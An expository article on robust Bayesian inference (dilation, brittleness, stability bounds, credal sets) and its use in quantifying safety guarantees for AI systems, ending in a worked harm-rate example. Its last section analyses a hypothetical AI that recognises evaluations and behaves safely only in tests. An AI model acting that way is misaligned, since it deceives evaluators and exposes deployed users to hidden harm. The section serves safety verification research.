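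With ε = 0.1, the probability that the first factory made the component ranges from 0.45 to 0.55 before the test and from 0.42 to 0.58 after it. The contamination that sets the lower bound consists entirely of batches from the second factory, good ones if the component passes and bad ones if it fails. Further independent tests of components from the same batch widen the range to 0.41 to 0.59, and no number of tests will narrow it again. An analyst who is confident that quality is unrelated to the factory can prevent this widening by contaminating only the factory probabilities.

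Dilation can lead someone who judges each option by its lowest expected payoff to pay to avoid information. In the contaminated-coin example, a ticket that pays 1 if the second coin lands heads has a lowest expected payoff of 0.45 before the first toss, but 0.41 after either result. This person would pay up to 0.04 to avoid seeing the first coin.

### Small changes to the sampling model

*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) describes its main result as an extreme case of dilation. The result allows the sampling model to vary as well as the prior.

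Suppose an instrument shows one of 1,000 readings. Hypotheses A and B each give every reading a probability of 0.001, and A has a prior probability of 0.99. If the instrument shows 500, the probability of A remains 0.99. Now suppose A is changed so that 500 is impossible and the other 999 readings share its probability. No event's probability under A changes by more than 0.001, but the posterior probability of A after a reading of 500 is now zero. Making the same change to B instead would make A certain.

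The theorem applies this step to a whole family of models. For each parameter value θ, the analyst may replace the model's distribution for the data with any other distribution within a distance α. The main version uses the Prokhorov distance, under which two distributions are close if one can be turned into the other by moving most of its probability a short way and a small remainder any distance. Under extra conditions on the family, the theorem also holds for total variation when the quantity of interest is, for example, the probability of a fixed event.

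The theorem requires every model in the original family to give positive probability to every small region of possible data. It also requires measurements precise enough that every model gives any region the size of the measurement error a probability below α. The posterior range then extends at least from the smallest to the largest value the original prior allowed for the quantity, apart from values with prior probability zero. This holds for any number of observations and any α above zero, provided the measurements are precise enough for that α.

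To push the answer towards a chosen value, the analyst alters every model that does not give roughly that value so that it assigns zero probability to a small region around the first observation. That observation then excludes the altered models, however well they explain the others, so more data cannot help.

The precision of the measurements matters more than the sample size. If the instrument had only ten possible readings, cutting a hole would change the model by 0.1 instead of 0.001. Owhadi and colleagues give a reassuring example with two outcomes per trial. A bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads, and a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times. The probability that it is the special coin is 0.91, and small errors in the number of coins or in their fairness barely change this answer.

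Brittleness can also occur when every prior in the class agrees on many features of the data distribution. In another of their examples, the analyst wants the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The class contains every prior that agrees with a stated joint distribution for the first k moments, which are the averages of X, X² and so on up to Xᵏ. If the stated distribution has a density, the posterior range for the mean approaches the whole interval as the measurements become more precise, however large k and the sample are.

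Owhadi and colleagues also quantify the trade-off between learning and robustness mentioned in the section on Huber's class. In one calculation, the upper prior probability of exceeding a threshold is 0.5. If all models must give the data the same probability, the upper posterior probability is also 0.5. It rises to 0.8 if the probability each model gives the data may differ from a reference value by a factor of up to 2 in either direction, and to 0.99 if the factor is 10. If the limit applies to each observation separately, the factors multiply, so a tolerance of 10% per observation gives an upper posterior probability of 0.87 after ten observations and above 0.9999 after fifty.

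### Are the damaging models relevant?

Owhadi and colleagues argue that worst-case priors depend on the data in every robust Bayesian analysis. If we reject models with a hole exactly where the data later fell, on the grounds that nobody would propose them, they say we must reject the whole approach. They also deny that the damaging models are isolated cases, since their number increases with the number of data points.

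The instrument example supports part of this answer. Suppose the original A is true, and someone places the hole in A at a random reading before seeing any data. The chance that at least one observation falls in the hole is 1% after ten observations and 63% after a thousand. A tiny error in a model can therefore become decisive even if nobody chose the error to fit the data.

But the error has to be of a particular kind, in which the changed A makes 500 impossible while leaving 499 and 501 as probable as before. An analyst who knows that the instrument's readings vary smoothly can rule out such an error. The theorem shows that closeness in total variation or Prokhorov distance does not express this knowledge.

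The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original A to the changed one is infinite, so a neighborhood based on this divergence would exclude the hole. Owhadi and colleagues object that finite data cannot show whether the true distribution is close to the model in this sense. They add that when the unknown is a function, most pairs of distributions are infinitely far apart by this measure.

### A bound on how far posteriors can move

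Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves positive results by measuring the changes differently. A Lipschitz bound says that the output changes by at most a constant times the change in the input. When only the prior changes, the bound is

distance between posteriors ≤ (2/Z) × distance between priors,

where both distances are total variation and Z is the marginal likelihood after scaling the likelihood so that it never exceeds 1. The likelihood must be bounded.

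When the scaled likelihood has a maximum of 1, 1/Z is the ratio from the start of this section, the peak likelihood divided by m0. In the normal example with a sample mean of 0, this ratio equals √(2n + 1). To guarantee that no posterior probability changes by more than 0.05, the priors must be within 0.014 of each other at n = 1, but within 0.0002 at n = 10,000. Such a guarantee exists for every data set, but it weakens as the data become more informative.

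Sprungk explains why this weakening does not contradict the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Under suitable conditions, the theorem guarantees that the posterior concentrates around the true value for any prior whose support includes that value, but a tiny change to the prior can remove the value from its support. In the normal example, deleting the base prior between −0.01 and 0.01 changes it by only 0.006 in total variation. If the sample mean is 0, the total variation distance between the two posteriors is 0.08 at n = 100 and 0.68 at n = 10,000. The distance approaches 1 as n grows, because one posterior concentrates at 0 and the other at the edges of the gap.

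The locations of the two posteriors still differ by only about 0.01. Total variation does not depend on how far apart values are. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it is small for these posteriors. Sprungk proves a bound for this distance too if, in addition, distances between parameter values are bounded and the likelihood does not change too quickly with θ.

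A second result bounds the effect of changing the likelihood, using the average change, over the prior, in the log-likelihood at the observed data. Cutting a hole in the likelihood at the observation makes this change infinite, so the bound does not cover the damaging models of Owhadi and colleagues. The theorems do not contradict each other, because Owhadi and colleagues consider models that give similar probabilities to events before the data arrive, whereas this bound concerns models that give similar probabilities to the data actually observed.

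An analyst can check the second condition for a specific source of error, such as a numerical approximation of known size. The condition is much harder to justify when the true sampling model is unknown, the case that worried Owhadi and colleagues.

### Repeated updating

Data often arrive in stages, and the analyst then updates the whole class repeatedly. A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. In *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025), Michele Caprio, Siu Lun Chau and Krikamol Muandet asked whether repeated updates of such a set converge to a fixed point, which is a set that the update leaves unchanged.

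Fixed-point theorems give general conditions for stability. For example, suppose an update shrinks the distance between any two credal sets by at least a fixed proportion. On a suitable space of credal sets, Banach's theorem then guarantees that the update has exactly one fixed point, and that repeated updating converges to it from any starting set.

Bayes' theorem does not always satisfy this condition. In the success-rate example, every prior in Huber's class with ε = 0.1 gives θ = 0.1 a probability of at least 0.72. If every trial fails, the class shrinks towards certainty that θ = 0.1, which is a fixed point. The class of all priors on the three values is another fixed point, because every distribution in it is the posterior that some prior in the class gives after a failure. Someone who starts with all priors will therefore still have all of them however many trials fail.

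A credal set can therefore stop changing while it is still wide. With real data the process is more complicated, because successes and failures update the set differently, and a set that one leaves unchanged may change under the other. Whether the set converges to a useful answer depends on which priors the starting class excludes. Huber's class does so in this example because every prior in it keeps a fixed share of the base prior's probability on the value that the failures support.

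## Choosing the size of a set of world models in AI verification

A world model is a probabilistic description of how an AI system's surroundings respond to it. Engineers who check the system against a set of world models have to choose the size of that set, just as a statistician chooses the size of a class of priors.

### Where the sets enter

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argued that developers of sufficiently risky AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. A guarantee requires a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. Their definition allows a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them.

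The cautious guarantee for a set of world models is the worst bound over its members. If a distribution over the models is used instead, the bound depends on their prior weights, and doubt about those weights leads back to classes of priors. The definition requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter for the specification, and to overestimate them where feasible, but it includes no rule for the size of a set.

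Dalrymple and colleagues turn to world models because they consider tests insufficient. In their example, an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without needing intervention, so its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a vehicle with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, and one that failed three times as often would still have a 5% chance. The inference also assumes that conditions stay the same, but human drivers might become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them.

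### Bounding harm with one prior over theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) want a guardrail that rejects an action if its probability of harm could be too high. They use a distribution over world models, which they call theories. Each theory gives its own probability of harm, and Bayes' theorem updates the theories' weights as data arrive.

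In a simple average, many theories that predict no harm would outweigh a correct one that does. Using the highest prediction of any theory would be safe, but one implausible theory could block every action. Bengio and colleagues instead select the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, and use its prediction as the bound.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted harm | Product |
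|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The average prediction is 0.028 and the highest is 0.9. The method selects theory B, so the bound is 0.2. If theory C is true, this bound is too low. Bengio and colleagues prove that if the observations are independent draws from the true theory, then with probability one the bound eventually reaches or exceeds the true probability of harm and never falls below it again.

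The proof assumes that the true theory has a prior weight above zero, that the theories form a countable list, and that no two of them give the same distribution of observations. Any positive weight is enough in the long run, but the theorem gives no bound on how long that takes. Bengio and colleagues note that each observation raises the log posterior odds of the true theory over a rival by, on average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. If that divergence is 0.01, cutting the true theory's prior weight from one in a thousand to one in a million adds about 690 observations to the wait. A guardrail also has to work during that wait, so the size of the weight matters.

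Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, analyse a different risk, that training a system to approximate a Bayesian posterior could produce a predictor that systematically understates harm. Under stated assumptions, they bound the probability of this by the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, and how much training can increase that share.

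They measure harm under the posterior, not the true distribution, so their result does not protect against a bad prior. They leave open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards, and warn that someone could engineer the prior or the data collection to steer the system towards harm.

The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm from an action with the log-odds of harm from abstaining. A density-ratio class is one way to allow for errors in the prior, although this is an inference and not part of the original proposal. If the prior odds could be wrong by a factor of ten, each log-odds could be wrong by up to 2.3 and the difference by up to 4.6, so a safety margin of 4.6 would cover the whole class.

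### Widths taken from data

Other researchers build sets from test data, so the sample size determines much of their width. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that estimate their position from noisy images. The researchers divide the possible states into tiles, record the position estimates in each tile, and replace the unknown probability of each estimate with a confidence interval. This gives an interval Markov decision process, in which the probability of moving from one state to another can lie anywhere in an interval. A model checker then searches the intervals for the probabilities that make safe behaviour least likely.

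In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. Peper and colleagues used 576 tiles with 200 estimates each and set the intervals' error level α at 0.05. The guaranteed probability of success was 0.69 from the usual starting point and 0.84 from a point close to the target. The guarantee was very conservative, since every run succeeded in four sets of 1,000 simulated runs under unchanged conditions.

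Even so, the intervals may be less reliable than α suggests. The published algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the tiles, so the 95% confidence appears to apply to each tile separately. In that case, the expected number of tiles whose interval misses the true probability could be as high as 29 out of 576. Setting ε separately for each of ten parameters causes the same problem.

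The algorithm also computes intervals only for estimates that occur in a tile's training data, so the model leaves out the others unless an implementation adds an interval for them. An estimate that never occurs in 200 observations could still have a probability of about 1.5%.

Peper and colleagues use a Bayesian check to decide whether the intervals still apply in a new environment. They start from a uniform prior for each tile, update it with new data, and compute the posterior probability that the new environment's probabilities lie inside the old intervals. The median of this posterior probability over the tiles was between 0.65 and 0.78 in the four unchanged environments and zero in ten environments with a large shift. In those ten, the agent succeeded in 2.5% to 50.5% of runs. They excluded smaller shifts because they could not clearly label them as inside or outside the model.

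Wider intervals are more likely to include a new environment, but they lower the guaranteed probability of success. Tile width also affects this guarantee. In a separate test, also with α at 0.05, the guaranteed probability was 0.9998 with tiles 0.5 units wide and 0.036 with tiles 1.0 units wide. The 0.9998 figure isn't comparable with the earlier 0.69, although the tile width was the same.

The check also depends on two choices, the median and the uniform prior. The median ignores how badly the worst half of the tiles fit, and an accident may need only a few bad tiles. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data gave misleadingly low values, but their theorem covers only their most conservative method. The uniform prior can also strongly influence the result. In their illustration, one tile has 28 observations and eleven possible errors, so the prior counts as eleven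 more observations and gives a total probability of 18% to errors that never occurred. Repeating the check over a class of priors would show how much the choice of prior matters.

A camera may detect an obstacle more reliably at one end of a tile than at the other. To account for this, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, combine confidence intervals with a logistic regression that estimates the variation within each tile. They tested the method on automatic emergency braking, including an object detector in a driving simulator, and report that their models were conservative in practice while simpler ones were not.

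In their definition, each transition either is impossible or has a probability interval that starts above zero. An excluded transition is therefore impossible in every member of the set, however wide the other intervals are. A density-ratio class with U = kL has the same limitation, because multiplying a base probability of zero by k still gives zero.

### Widths chosen by validation or supplied by the user

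In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) apply Huber's contamination directly to the distribution of future outcomes rather than to a prior. They choose the decision with the lowest worst-case expected loss, which is (1 − ε) times the average loss under the uncontaminated distribution plus ε times the largest possible loss. If losses have no upper limit, the worst-case expected loss is infinite for every ε above zero.

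To avoid this, the method restricts the contamination to a bounded "bulk" set that contains most outcomes, and uses held-out data to certify how much probability may lie outside it. With m held-out points and 95% confidence, the smallest probability it can certify is √(ln 40 / (2m)), which is 4.3% for 1,000 points. Certifying that less than 0.1% lies outside would take about 1.8 million points. The number is this large partly because the method uses a general inequality. With an exact binomial bound, 3,000 held-out points would be enough if the set extended to the most extreme of them.

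Chen and colleagues say that the true amount of contamination in later use cannot be determined from the training data. They treat ε as a robustness budget and choose it by validation. In an experiment on California house prices, they trained on the eastern half of the data, chose ε by testing on separate blocks within that half, and then made predictions for the westernmost fifth. The average error was about $107,000, compared with $123,000 for the best competing method.

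They also trained classifiers on online comments. Their method classified 52% of the worst-served group correctly, compared with 46% for an established method that guards against changes in group sizes and 2% for ordinary training. Its overall accuracy was 83%, compared with 89% for ordinary training. In a simulated stock-ordering problem, the method gave the best balance of average cost and variability when 10% or 20% of the test data were contaminated, but a large ε was too cautious when none were.

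These results support validation when the validation data contain shifts similar to those in later use. They give little guidance on rare disasters, which validation data may not contain. The restriction to the bulk set also removes such disasters from the contamination. Chen and colleagues bound the disasters' contribution separately, but that bound uses quantities that are generally unobservable before deployment.

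*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) lets the user choose the width of the set of distributions. It calculates bounds on the probability that a neural network's output is safe when the distributions of its inputs are partly unknown. The user describes each input by assigning imprecise weights to intervals of values, which extends the belief functions from an earlier section. The user also sets limits on the copula, a function that describes how the inputs depend on each other. The bounds hold for every distribution consistent with these weights and limits.

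Assumptions about dependence can matter more than the width of any single interval. Dalrymple and colleagues mention two redundant components that each fail with probability at most 1/n, and fail together with probability at most 1/n² if the failures are independent. If n is 100, the bound on joint failure is one in 10,000 with independence, but one in 100 without it, because both components may fail in the same situations.

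### A harm rate after 1,000 harmless trials

This hypothetical example applies the classes from earlier sections to a safety decision. An AI system has an unknown harm rate θ, the probability that one use causes harm. The base prior for θ is a Beta(1, 1000) distribution, whose density is highest at zero. It has a mean of about 0.001 and assigns a probability of 0.05 to harm rates above 0.003. The system causes no harm in 1,000 independent trials. An evaluator will approve it only if the posterior probability of a harm rate above 0.003 is less than 0.01.

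Under the base prior, that posterior probability is 0.997²⁰⁰⁰, or 0.0025. The marginal likelihood m0 is 0.5, and the highest likelihood for any rate above 0.003 approaches 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.0496. Huber's formula with ε = 0.1 then gives

Upper = (0.00111 + 0.00496) / (0.45000 + 0.00496) = 0.0133.

With ε = 0.01, the upper probability is only 0.0035, so the decision depends on ε. The table compares this class with three others. The last column gives the break-even size, at which the upper probability reaches 0.01.

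| What may vary | Upper probability that θ exceeds 0.003 | Break-even size |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary contamination, ε = 0.1 | 0.0133 | ε = 0.07 |
| Contamination whose density never rises with θ, ε = 0.1 | 0.0042 | ε = 0.36 |
| Density-ratio class, k = 10 | 0.024 | k = 4.1 |
| Every prior that gives θ ≤ 0.001 a probability of 0.9 | 0.0148 | probability 0.93 |

The last row has no base prior. It illustrates conservative Bayesian inference, which assesses safety-critical systems such as autonomous vehicles using the worst prior consistent with a few stated beliefs. The worst prior here puts 90% of its weight at a harm rate of 0.001 and 10% just above 0.003. An evaluator who is at least 93% sure beforehand that the rate is no higher than 0.001 could approve the system without specifying anything else about the prior.

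An evaluator should report the break-even sizes along with the upper probability. If the break-even k is 4.1, someone who thinks the prior odds could be wrong by a factor of three can accept the conclusion, but someone who suspects a factor of ten cannot. The evaluator can also collect more data, and about 110 more harmless trials would bring the upper probability for ε = 0.1 below 0.01.

The restriction in the second row raises the break-even ε from 0.07 to 0.36. It assumes that, even if the base prior is wrong, a higher harm rate is never more plausible than a lower one. That may be reasonable for many small, unrelated faults. It would be wrong if engineers suspected a specific defect that appears in 0.4% of uses, because harm rates near 0.004 would then be more plausible than slightly lower ones. The evaluator should therefore justify the restriction with knowledge of the system, and not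 adopt it because it narrows the range.

Neither ε = 0.1 nor k = 10 is always more cautious. The density-ratio class gives the higher upper probability that the rate exceeds 0.003. The base prior makes a rate above 0.01 very unlikely, and for that event contamination gives an upper probability of about one in 100,000, compared with about one in 54 million for the density-ratio class. Which figure to use depends on whether the evaluator's doubt about the prior is absolute or relative, as in the earlier comparison of ε and k. Applying that distinction to AI verification is an inference, not a published rule.

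### A hazard that the tests cannot reveal

All of these classes assume that the harm rate is the same in trials and in real use. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that testing cannot easily rule out a system that detects features unique to the test environment and behaves differently there. Bengio and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that AI systems can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour.

To include this possibility, add a world model that predicts no harm in tests and certain harm in use, and suppose that the base prior gives it zero weight. It predicts every passed test with certainty, so its likelihood stays at 1. The marginal likelihood of n passed tests under the base prior is 1000/(1000 + n), so under arbitrary contamination the upper probability of the hazard is

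ε / [(1 − ε) × 1000/(1000 + n) + ε].

| Passed tests | Contamination, ε = 0.1 | Density ratio, k = 10, base weight 0 | Density ratio, k = 10, base weight 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 9,000 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.091 |

Under contamination, the upper probability of harm in use rises as the system passes more tests, because the tests make harm rates above zero less plausible relative to the hazard. They do not favor the hazard over a perfectly safe system, since the test results would be the same under both. If the base prior put half its weight on a harm rate of exactly zero, the upper probability would reach only 0.17 after 9,000 tests and could never exceed 0.18. It would be at least 0.10 under any base prior.

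The density-ratio class gives the hazard an upper probability of zero only because the base prior excluded it. If the base prior gives the hazard even one chance in a thousand, the hazard's upper probability rises with the number of passed tests under this class too. An evaluator who reports the zero without mentioning the exclusion presents an assumption as a result.

The example also shows why the 2024 theorem of Bengio and colleagues requires theories that predict different observations. Suppose a safe theory and a hazard theory both predict that every test will pass, but the probability of harm in use is 0.001 under the safe theory and 1 under the hazard theory. Their rule selects the hazard theory only if its weight is above about 0.001. If its weight is 0.0001, further tests never change the ratio of the two weights, so the bound stays at 0.001 even if the hazard is real.

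Tests help if the hazard is not perfectly hidden. Suppose each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking enough like real use to trigger the harm. With ε = 0.1, the upper probability of this hazard is 0.076 after 1,000 passed tests and about 0.00014 after 9,000. To rely on these figures, the evaluator has to justify the claim that each test has at least that chance of triggering any hazard in the set. The evaluator could support this claim by making the tests more realistic, but not by running more of the same tests.

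A proof that covers all of a system's inputs, relative to a world model, could also help. Dalrymple and colleagues include such proofs, which could rule out harmful behaviour that the system shows only when it recognises real use. They would not rule out a change in the surroundings that the world model omits, such as the more aggressive drivers.

An evaluator may find ε = 0.1 reasonable for errors in the harm rate θ but far too high for a perfectly hidden hazard. Bose's combination of several kinds of contamination suggests giving each its own weight, although applying this to world models is an inference. The evaluator could allow a weight of 0.1 for errors in θ and 0.001 for hidden hazards. The hazard's upper probability would then be 0.002 after 1,000 passed tests and 0.011 after 9,000.

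To keep that probability below 0.01, the evaluator would have to justify a hazard weight below 0.0045 after 1,000 tests and below 0.0009 after 9,000. The justification has to come from evidence other than the passed tests, because the hazard model predicted all of those passes. Such evidence could be an inspection of the system or a trial in conditions that the system cannot distinguish from real use.
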